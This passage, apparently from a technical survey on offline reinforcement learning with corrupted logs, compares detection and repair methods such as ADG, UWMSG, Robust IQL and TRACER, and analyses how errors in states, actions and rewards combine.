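After training, ADG runs the detector on each recorded window without adding noise, and the detector predicts how much noise the window already contains. For an accurate entry, the prediction should be close to zero. ADG scores each entry by the squared size of the noise predicted at the window's central step, rescales the scores to between 0 and 1, and flags any entry above 0.20. The detector uses the neighbouring steps to make this prediction. Detection and repair improved greatly as the window grew from one step to seven,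 and changed little beyond that.

ADG then trains a second network, the denoiser, on the entries that passed, using the ordinary diffusion loss and ignoring flagged steps within each window. The denoiser removes the noise from each flagged window, and ADG keeps only the repaired central entry. Using one network for both flagging and repair worked less well.

The score depends on the square of the error, so an error half as large produces a quarter of the signal, and small errors are likely to go undetected. The rescaling may also be a weakness. If it uses the smallest and largest scores, a single extreme entry, which an attacker might plant, could push the scores of ordinary false entries below 0.20.

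The table compares five algorithms before and after repair, averaged over 12 tasks. "All three" means that states, actions and rewards are false.

| Algorithm | Random states | Random, all three | Adversarial states | Adversarial, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 10.6 → 15.4 | 0.9 → 10.2 | 12.2 → 14.0 | 0.8 → 9.5 |
| IQL | 24.9 → 37.4 | 19.0 → 34.0 | 32.2 → 37.9 | 33.6 → 42.0 |
| Robust IQL | 24.7 → 40.2 | 22.9 → 37.0 | 31.1 → 39.4 | 27.5 → 39.4 |
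| Decision Transformer | 45.0 → 58.3 | 32.7 → 41.0 | 46.2 → 60.4 | 47.8 → 54.1 |
| RDT | 51.9 → 57.8 | 51.8 → 55.7 | 51.3 → 57.6 | 41.7 → 49.3 |

Repair raises every average score, and when states are corrupted, the ordinary Decision Transformer trained on repaired data outperforms RDT trained on the unrepaired data. The paper claims that this holds in nearly all cases of random corruption, but when all three fields are corrupted, the Decision Transformer with repair scores 41.0 and RDT without repair scores 51.8. RDT gains the least from repair and sometimes does worse with it. With random corruption in all three fields, its score drops on 6 of the 12 tasks. With adversarial corruption of states, it drops from 116.6 to 93.4 on the Adroit hammer task.

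IQL and Robust IQL also did better on repaired logs than on logs from which the experimenters had removed every false entry. Deleting a state from a trajectory breaks the transitions on both sides of it, so removing 30% of the states can leave a Q-learning method with only about half of its transitions.

In a test of missing data, with 30% of the actions set to zero, the average score over the three walking robots was 8.3 without repair and 36.5 with ADG. The score on clean data was 60.2, so ADG recovered just over half of the loss. On the Walker2d log, the whole repair took 0.78 hours, while training IQL took 3.9 hours.

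### Faults in real robot logs

*ZERITH V2.5* (2026) lists faults in public robot datasets that the standard test leaves out, including poses recorded as zero, duplicated states and actions, gaps in the action stream, and a delay of about one second in one collection. Some of these have a known cause and a simple repair. If the actions lag behind the states by one second, shifting them by one second restores the correct pairs without inventing any values.

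*UniWAM* (2026) and *AtomEgo* (2026) look for such delays by shifting the state and action sequences relative to each other until they match best. They also smooth each sequence and look for sudden departures from the smoothed version. AtomEgo's checks can reveal dropped actions and robots that appear to move before receiving a command. This quality control cut its dataset by 12%, from 3,033 to 2,659 hours.

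*Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) applied similar checks to about 10,200 hours of robot data. Its test of whether states and actions move in the same direction flagged 8.8 hours, or less than 0.1%. The threshold for sudden jumps is lenient enough to spare fast but genuine movements. The released data includes the flagged frames and marks them, so users can decide what to exclude. The paper does not claim that the checks improve policies.

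*Auditing Instruction-Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations* (2026) also looks for bad data, finding recordings whose written instruction does not match the movement. It does not need examples already marked as correct. Removing these recordings improved policies on tasks where the robot needs the instruction to choose its action. The detectors in *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for finding anomalies in trajectories, first learn from normal trajectories, which the owner of a corrupted log may not have.

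### When an unusual record is true

Repair can do more harm than down-weighting when a detector flags an accurate record as corrupted. If a patient dies after a treatment that usually works, down-weighting the record only makes the algorithm learn less from the death. Replacing the reward with the predicted one records the death as a recovery, which adds false evidence that the treatment is safe.

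This risk depends on what share of the records are false. Suppose a detector flags 95% of false records and 5% of accurate ones. In a log of 10,000 records with a corruption rate of 30%, it flags 2,850 false records and 350 accurate ones, so 11% of the repairs change accurate records. At a corruption rate of 1%, it flags 95 false records and 495 accurate ones, and that share rises to 84%. RDT's precision of 80% to 90% comes from a test in which 30% of the actions were false, and it could be much lower on a cleaner log.

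*ADG* found the same trade-off when varying its threshold. Lowering the threshold made the method change more entries that were already accurate, which lost information, while raising it left more false entries in place. A threshold of 0.20 gave the smallest error on a Walker2d log, and the paper used it for all tasks, but measuring that error requires the true data.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, recommends checking the integrity of records before labelling their outcomes, so that genuine failures stay in the data. In its example, a dropped cup and a frozen camera can both produce a failed episode, but only the dropped cup provides information about the robot's behaviour. A detector that scores entries only by how unusual they are cannot reliably tell these cases apart.

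Keeping several possible values for a corrupted entry is safer than choosing one. *Missing Data Multiple Imputation for Tabular Q-Learning in Online RL* (Chasalow, Wu and Murphy, 2025) does this for missing data during online learning and reports preliminary grid-world evidence that it can help. With an offline log, the algorithm could use disagreement among the candidate values as a sign that a repair is uncertain.

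*Ambient Diffusion Policy* (2026) keeps jerky trajectories as recorded but trains the policy on them only at high noise levels, where their general direction is still visible and the jerks are not. In a maze, this method gave a success rate of at least 99%, with movements twice as smooth as those from ordinary training on all the data. Discarding the jerky trajectories led to poor performance. The jerky movements really happened, so the experiment does not test false records, but the same approach could let a suspect record contribute without overwriting it.

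If someone can verify a small part of the log, they can use it to set the weights. *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (2025) trains a classifier to distinguish verified trajectories from the rest and gives more weight to trajectories that resemble the verified ones. This doesn't require knowing how the corruption arose, but trajectories from patients with a rare disease would again lose weight if the verified set included no such patients.

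Qiu and colleagues argue that defences must go beyond simple outlier detection, because an attacker can plan changes that stay close to the normal pattern of the data. A repair method may miss these changes and then use the corrupted records as clean examples when it corrects others.

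## Why does protecting one component at a time fall short?

There is good evidence that a defence built for one component works unevenly on others and needs different settings for different components. Errors in several components may also reinforce each other, but this is much less certain, because the usual test of simultaneous corruption also contains far more corruption than tests of a single component.

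### Uncertainty weighting outside its original test

Ye and colleagues designed UWMSG to handle false rewards and next states. It gives less weight to records on which its Q functions disagree; MSG is the same method without the weights. Two other papers ran UWMSG on the standard test, with 30% of one field corrupted at a scale of 1. The table gives mean scores over the three walking robots under random corruption. The 2023 column comes from Yang, Zhong and colleagues, and the 2024 column from Yang, Wang and colleagues.

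| Corrupted field | MSG | UWMSG, 2023 | UWMSG, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | 2.1 | 5.0 | 7.3 |
| Actions | 38.3 | 65.7 | 47.0 |
| Rewards | 20.3 | 55.6 | 52.8 |
| Next states | 7.2 | 9.6 | 3.1 |

Weighting more than doubled the score with false rewards but barely improved it with false next states. It also helped with false actions, which it was not designed to handle. Some benefit there is plausible, because a false action leaves the recorded state-action pair with a target that belongs to a different action.

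The poor result with next states partly reflects a harsher test. In the original experiments on Walker2d and Hopper, Ye and colleagues altered 10% of the next states at a scale of 0.5. The standard test alters three times as many next states by up to twice as much, so the total noise is six times as large. The amount of reward noise hardly changed, and was identical on Walker2d. Consistent with this, UWMSG originally earned about the same return on Hopper with false rewards (2,021) as with false next states (2,116), but in the 2024 test it scored 60.8 with false rewards and 6.1 with false next states.

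HalfCheetah doesn't fit this explanation as well. The original test had slightly more next-state noise there than the standard one, and UWMSG already did badly, with a return of 1,425 compared with 7,300 under false rewards. Its result under attack also didn't carry over to the later tests. Its return was 4,144 with 30% of the next states attacked at a scale of 1.2, but the two later tests, with a slightly weaker attack, gave normalised scores of only 10.9 and 5.0. However, Ye and colleagues used data from a single mediocre policy, while the later tests used the mixed medium-replay log.

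Unfamiliarity with UWMSG is an unlikely cause, because Rui Yang and Tong Zhang worked on both UWMSG and the 2023 test. The 2023 paper suggests that UWMSG's explicit uncertainty estimates are still unstable. The weights may instead be sound and MSG a poor base for them, since its policy maximises Q instead of imitating recorded actions. Robust IQL beats UWMSG even with false rewards, by 70.5 to 55.6, but the two methods differ in too many ways to show whether MSG is the cause. Adding the same weights to IQL would be a better test.

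### Settings that depend on the false field

Robust IQL has defences for every field, but its published scores rely on different settings for different fields. Yang, Zhong and colleagues searched 24 combinations of the number of Q functions K, the quantile α and the Huber threshold δ. They chose nine different combinations across the 12 cases of random corruption. The table lists the thresholds they chose for HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper, in that order.

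| Corrupted field | δ, random corruption | δ, adversarial corruption |
|---|---|---|
| States | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 1, 1 |
| Actions | 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Rewards | 3, 3, 1 | 1, 3, 0.1 |
| Next states | 3, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Under random corruption, the thresholds for states and actions never overlap those for rewards and next states. When both states and next states are corrupted, the threshold must therefore be a compromise, such as δ = 1, which generally did well when all four fields were corrupted.

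Choosing the quantile involves a similar conflict. A low α worked best when all four fields were corrupted, but it can be too pessimistic when only next states are corrupted.

The chosen threshold depends on the type of corruption as well as the field. For corrupted rewards on Hopper, it was 1 under random corruption and 0.1 under attack. A user would therefore have to know which field is corrupted and whether the corruption is random or an attack. Someone who didn't know could pick the setting with the best worst-case score, but that requires the score of every setting on every field, and the paper gives only the chosen settings for the single-field tests.

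The choice of threshold can greatly affect the score of TRACER, which learns a distribution of returns. With attacked rewards on Hopper, Yang, Wang and colleagues raised its score from 51.3 to 82.2 by lowering the threshold from 1 to 0.01. With random false next states, a threshold of 0.1 scored best, at 57.5, and the scores for the four thresholds spanned 13 points. Each score comes from only two training runs, but the 31-point difference is far larger than TRACER's average lead of one or two points over Robust IQL in the single-field tests.

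Those single-field comparisons are also less controlled than they appear. Yang, Wang and colleagues say they took TRACER's settings for K, α and the threshold directly from Robust IQL, but the published tables match on all three in only 5 of 24 cases.

Methods that continue to learn online have the same problem. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* sets two parameters to 0.1 and 3 for most attacks. It raises them to 0.3 and 10 for its mixed attack, which combines false next states in the old log with false rewards and next states in the new data.

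### One record with three errors

All the fields of a record enter the same value estimate. If hats mark false entries, the error that IQL tries to remove from Q is

$$\hat r+\gamma V(\hat s')-Q(\hat s,a)=\big[r+\gamma V(s')-Q(s,a)\big]+\big[\hat r-r\big]+\gamma\big[V(\hat s')-V(s')\big]+\big[Q(s,a)-Q(\hat s,a)\big].$$

The first bracket is the error the accurate record would have produced, and each other bracket comes from one false field. For fixed value functions, the brackets add up, so they can reinforce or cancel each other.

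Suppose a patient with a blood pressure of 90 received a low dose. The true reward is 1, the next state is worth 10, and γ is 0.9, so the target is 10, which Q has already learned. In the log, the pressure is 60, for which the low dose is worth only 2. The logged reward is −1, and the logged next state is worth 2.

The imitation weights in the table are calculated assuming that the record moves Q by one eighth of its error, β is 3, the advantage was zero beforehand, and V has not yet changed.

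| False entries | Target | Q at the recorded state | Error | Imitation weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 10 | 2 | +8 | 20 |
| Reward | 8 | 10 | −2 | 0.47 |
| Next state | 2.8 | 10 | −7.2 | 0.07 |
| All three | 0.8 | 2 | −1.2 | 0.64 |

IQL next fits V to the Q-values of the better recorded actions. If only the state is false, Q for the low dose at a pressure of 60 rises from 2 to 3, which raises V there. The targets for accurate records of patients whose pressure drops to 60 are then too high. If all three entries are false, Q barely changes, so this record distorts the value estimates much less, but the policy still learns from it to give a dose to the wrong patient.

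The errors multiply in the imitation step instead of adding, so the weight of 0.64 is the product of the three weights above it. Errors in the same direction can therefore do much more harm together than separately. If the false reward were 3 and the false next state were worth 18, those two errors would be +2 and +7.2. Separately, the three false entries would give weights of about 20, 2 and 15. Together they would give more than 600, which IQL would cap at 100.

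With the Huber loss, by contrast, three errors can do more damage in separate records than in the same record. The loss limits how much each record can change Q, so a record with three large errors changes it no more than a record with one.

The standard simultaneous attack does not exploit the multiplication. It changes states and actions to lower their Q values, which makes the recorded target too high for the recorded pair. Its changes to next states and positive rewards make the target too low. When both kinds of change affect the same record, they partly cancel. An attacker who coordinated the fields could make all the errors push the target in the same direction.

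Errors in separate records can also interact, because all records train the same V. A false next state makes the algorithm evaluate V at a posture that may be impossible. If states are false too, the algorithm also trains V on some such postures. That might spread bad values or make the network's estimates there less extreme. It therefore isn't clear in advance whether the two errors together do more harm than either alone.

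### Scores with all four fields corrupted

Yang, Wang and colleagues tested simultaneous corruption at a rate of 30% per field. The table gives mean scores on the medium-replay logs over four training runs, with standard errors.

| Robot and corruption | IQL | Robust IQL | TRACER |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, random | 24.8 ± 0.6 | 29.9 ± 1.0 | 33.0 ± 0.4 |
| HalfCheetah, adversarial | 11.1 ± 0.5 | 17.9 ± 1.4 | 19.7 ± 2.8 |
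| Walker2d, random | 12.4 ± 2.0 | 17.4 ± 3.0 | 23.6 ± 2.3 |
| Walker2d, adversarial | 16.6 ± 2.7 | 9.2 ± 1.4 | 17.2 ± 1.6 |
| Hopper, random | 25.3 ± 15.3 | 22.5 ± 10.0 | 28.8 ± 7.1 |
| Hopper, adversarial | 19.6 ± 1.1 | 24.7 ± 6.2 | 24.8 ± 7.1 |
| Mean | 18.3 | 20.3 | 24.5 |

The methods that learn values have lost most of their advantage over behaviour cloning, which averages 16.0. IQL leads it by about two points here, down from about 20 when one field was randomly corrupted. UWMSG averages 7.1, slightly less than MSG's 7.5, so its weights no longer help. CQL averages 4.7 and EDAC 0.7.

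IQL beats Robust IQL in two cases. On Hopper, the difference is less than 3 points, which is within the noise given standard errors of 10 and 15. On Walker2d under attack, IQL's lead of 7.4 points is more than twice its combined standard error, so Robust IQL's additions may have hurt performance there.

TRACER has the highest mean in every row, but its lead over Robust IQL exceeds two combined standard errors in only two of the six cases: HalfCheetah with random corruption and Walker2d under attack. On Hopper under attack, the lead is 0.1. TRACER was also tuned for this test, with a Huber threshold of 0.001 for Hopper under attack.

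Robust IQL's scores fell further on other logs. On Walker2d's medium-expert log, it scored more than 100 with random errors in any one field but only 23.6 with errors in all four. On Hopper's medium-expert log, its score dropped from 76–93 to 3.9, and on one Ant Maze task with a corruption rate of 0.2, it dropped from 18–65 to zero. With errors in all four fields, TRACER scored 47.0, 55.5 and 7.5 on the same three datasets. The single-field scores come from Yang, Zhong and colleagues, who trained on batches of 256 records, while the simultaneous tests used batches of 64, so the difference in batch size may explain part of the fall.

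The methods rank differently at lower corruption rates. When Yang, Zhong and colleagues corrupted all four fields at rates of 0.1 and 0.2, Robust IQL clearly outperformed the other methods. CQL nearly matched IQL in those tests, although it scored far lower than IQL at a rate of 0.3.

### More corruption or a harmful combination?

With random corruption, Robust IQL's average score falls from 60.0 when one field is corrupted to 23.3 when all four are. Some of that drop would occur even if the errors did not interact, because corrupting all four fields at a 30% rate alters four times as many entries as corrupting one, and affects 76% of records (1 − 0.7⁴).

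We can estimate how much by adding up the losses from the four single-field tests, using clean scores inferred from the published average losses.

| Method and corruption | Clean score | Sum of the four losses | Predicted score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust IQL, random | 72 | 49 | 23 | 23.3 |
| Robust IQL, adversarial | 72 | 63 | 9 | 17.3 |
| IQL, random | 63 | 79 | below 0 | 20.8 |
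| IQL, adversarial | 61 | 113 | below 0 | 15.7 |

For Robust IQL with random corruption, adding the losses predicts almost exactly the score that Yang, Wang and colleagues observed. In the other three rows, the methods did better than predicted. The IQL predictions are crude, because a method cannot lose much more than its whole score. Still, there is no sign in these averages that errors in different fields make each other worse.

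The Walker2d medium-expert log suggests the opposite. If Robust IQL's clean score is close to 113, its best single-field result, the four separate losses total about 14 points, so the score under combined corruption should be about 100. It was 23.6. This is the best evidence that corruptions do more harm together than the sum of their separate effects, but the difference in batch size weakens it.

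*Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* provides a partial test by comparing false states alone with a mixture of false states, actions and rewards, each at a rate of 30%. The mixture affects 66% of the records. With random corruption, adding false actions and rewards made almost no difference. IQL averaged 34.7 with false states and 34.2 with the mixture, while Robust IQL averaged 33.5 and 34.4. Under attack, IQL fell from 31.1 to 13.8 and Robust IQL from 43.2 to 33.2. Attacked actions do a lot of damage on their own, so the drop does not show that the corrupted fields interact.

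The same paper shows that the share of false records is a poor measure of damage. On HalfCheetah, IQL scored 20.9 with the random mixture but 15.2 when half of the states were false and everything else was accurate. The size of the errors can be an equally poor measure. When Yang, Zhong and colleagues doubled the scale of random corruption in single fields, Robust IQL's mean score on Walker2d and Hopper went from 70.5 to 71.6.

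Results on Hopper allow a rough comparison of simultaneous and single-field corruption at a similar share of false records. Yang, Wang and colleagues also tested simultaneous random corruption at a rate of 0.1 per field, which affects 34% of the records, close to the 30% in the single-field tests. Robust IQL scored 43.9, well below its single-field mean of 72.3, while TRACER scored 79.6, above its single-field mean of 72.8. The two methods therefore suggest opposite answers about whether simultaneous corruption does more harm. Robust IQL's result is also doubtful because its score rose to 55.9 when the rate increased to 0.2.

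### An experiment that would separate the two

A fair comparison would keep the number of altered entries fixed. With a budget of 30% of N, the experimenter could create three kinds of log:

- one field false in 30% of the records, repeated for each field
- each of the four fields false in a different 7.5% of the records
- all four fields false in the same 7.5% of the records

The first two kinds have the same number of false records and false entries. The third shows whether it matters that several errors fall in the same record. The experiment would also need logs with each field false on its own at 7.5%, because damage need not grow in proportion to the corruption rate. If $S_0$ is the clean score, $S_f$ the score with only field f false at that rate, and $S_{\text{all}}$ the score with all four false, the interaction is

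$$I=(S_0-S_{\text{all}})-\sum_{f}(S_0-S_f).$$

A positive value means that the errors do more damage in combination than separately. The scale of the errors in each field should stay the same throughout.

The published tests of Robust IQL, TRACER and sharpness-aware minimisation do not include this comparison, and four training runs per score would be too few for it. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 10, the standard error of I is $10\sqrt{14/n}$ for n runs per condition. That is about 19 points with four runs and 5 points with 56. Detecting a large interaction, like the apparent one on Walker2d's medium-expert log, would take far fewer runs.

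### When one defence is enough

Protecting a single field is reasonable when the dataset's owner knows where the errors arose and has good reason to trust the other fields. For example, people may have assigned the rewards afterwards while instruments recorded everything else. If an audit finds mistakes only in the rewards, the owner can tune a method to handle false rewards, but checking or relabelling them may be even better.

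Guessing wrong about which field is corrupted can lead to a much lower score. With random false actions, EDAC scores 77.1 and Robust IQL 72.7, so EDAC looks like the better choice if only actions are noisy. With random false states, EDAC scores 1.0 and Robust IQL 39.4. For a user who thinks the errors are in one of these two fields but isn't sure which, EDAC has the higher expected score only if the chance that the states are false is below about 10%.

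Even a known fault in one sensor can corrupt more than one field. A blood pressure cuff that reads 10 points too low puts errors in both the state s and the next state s', and also in the reward r if the hospital calculates rewards from the same readings. A defence for states alone would leave the other errors. These errors also share a cause, whereas those in the standard test are independent.

If the hospital knows the cause, it can fix the data more simply by adding the 10 points back and recalculating the rewards. If it doesn't know the size of the error, it can drop the cuff's readings from every record, provided the remaining measurements are enough to choose a dose and score the outcome.
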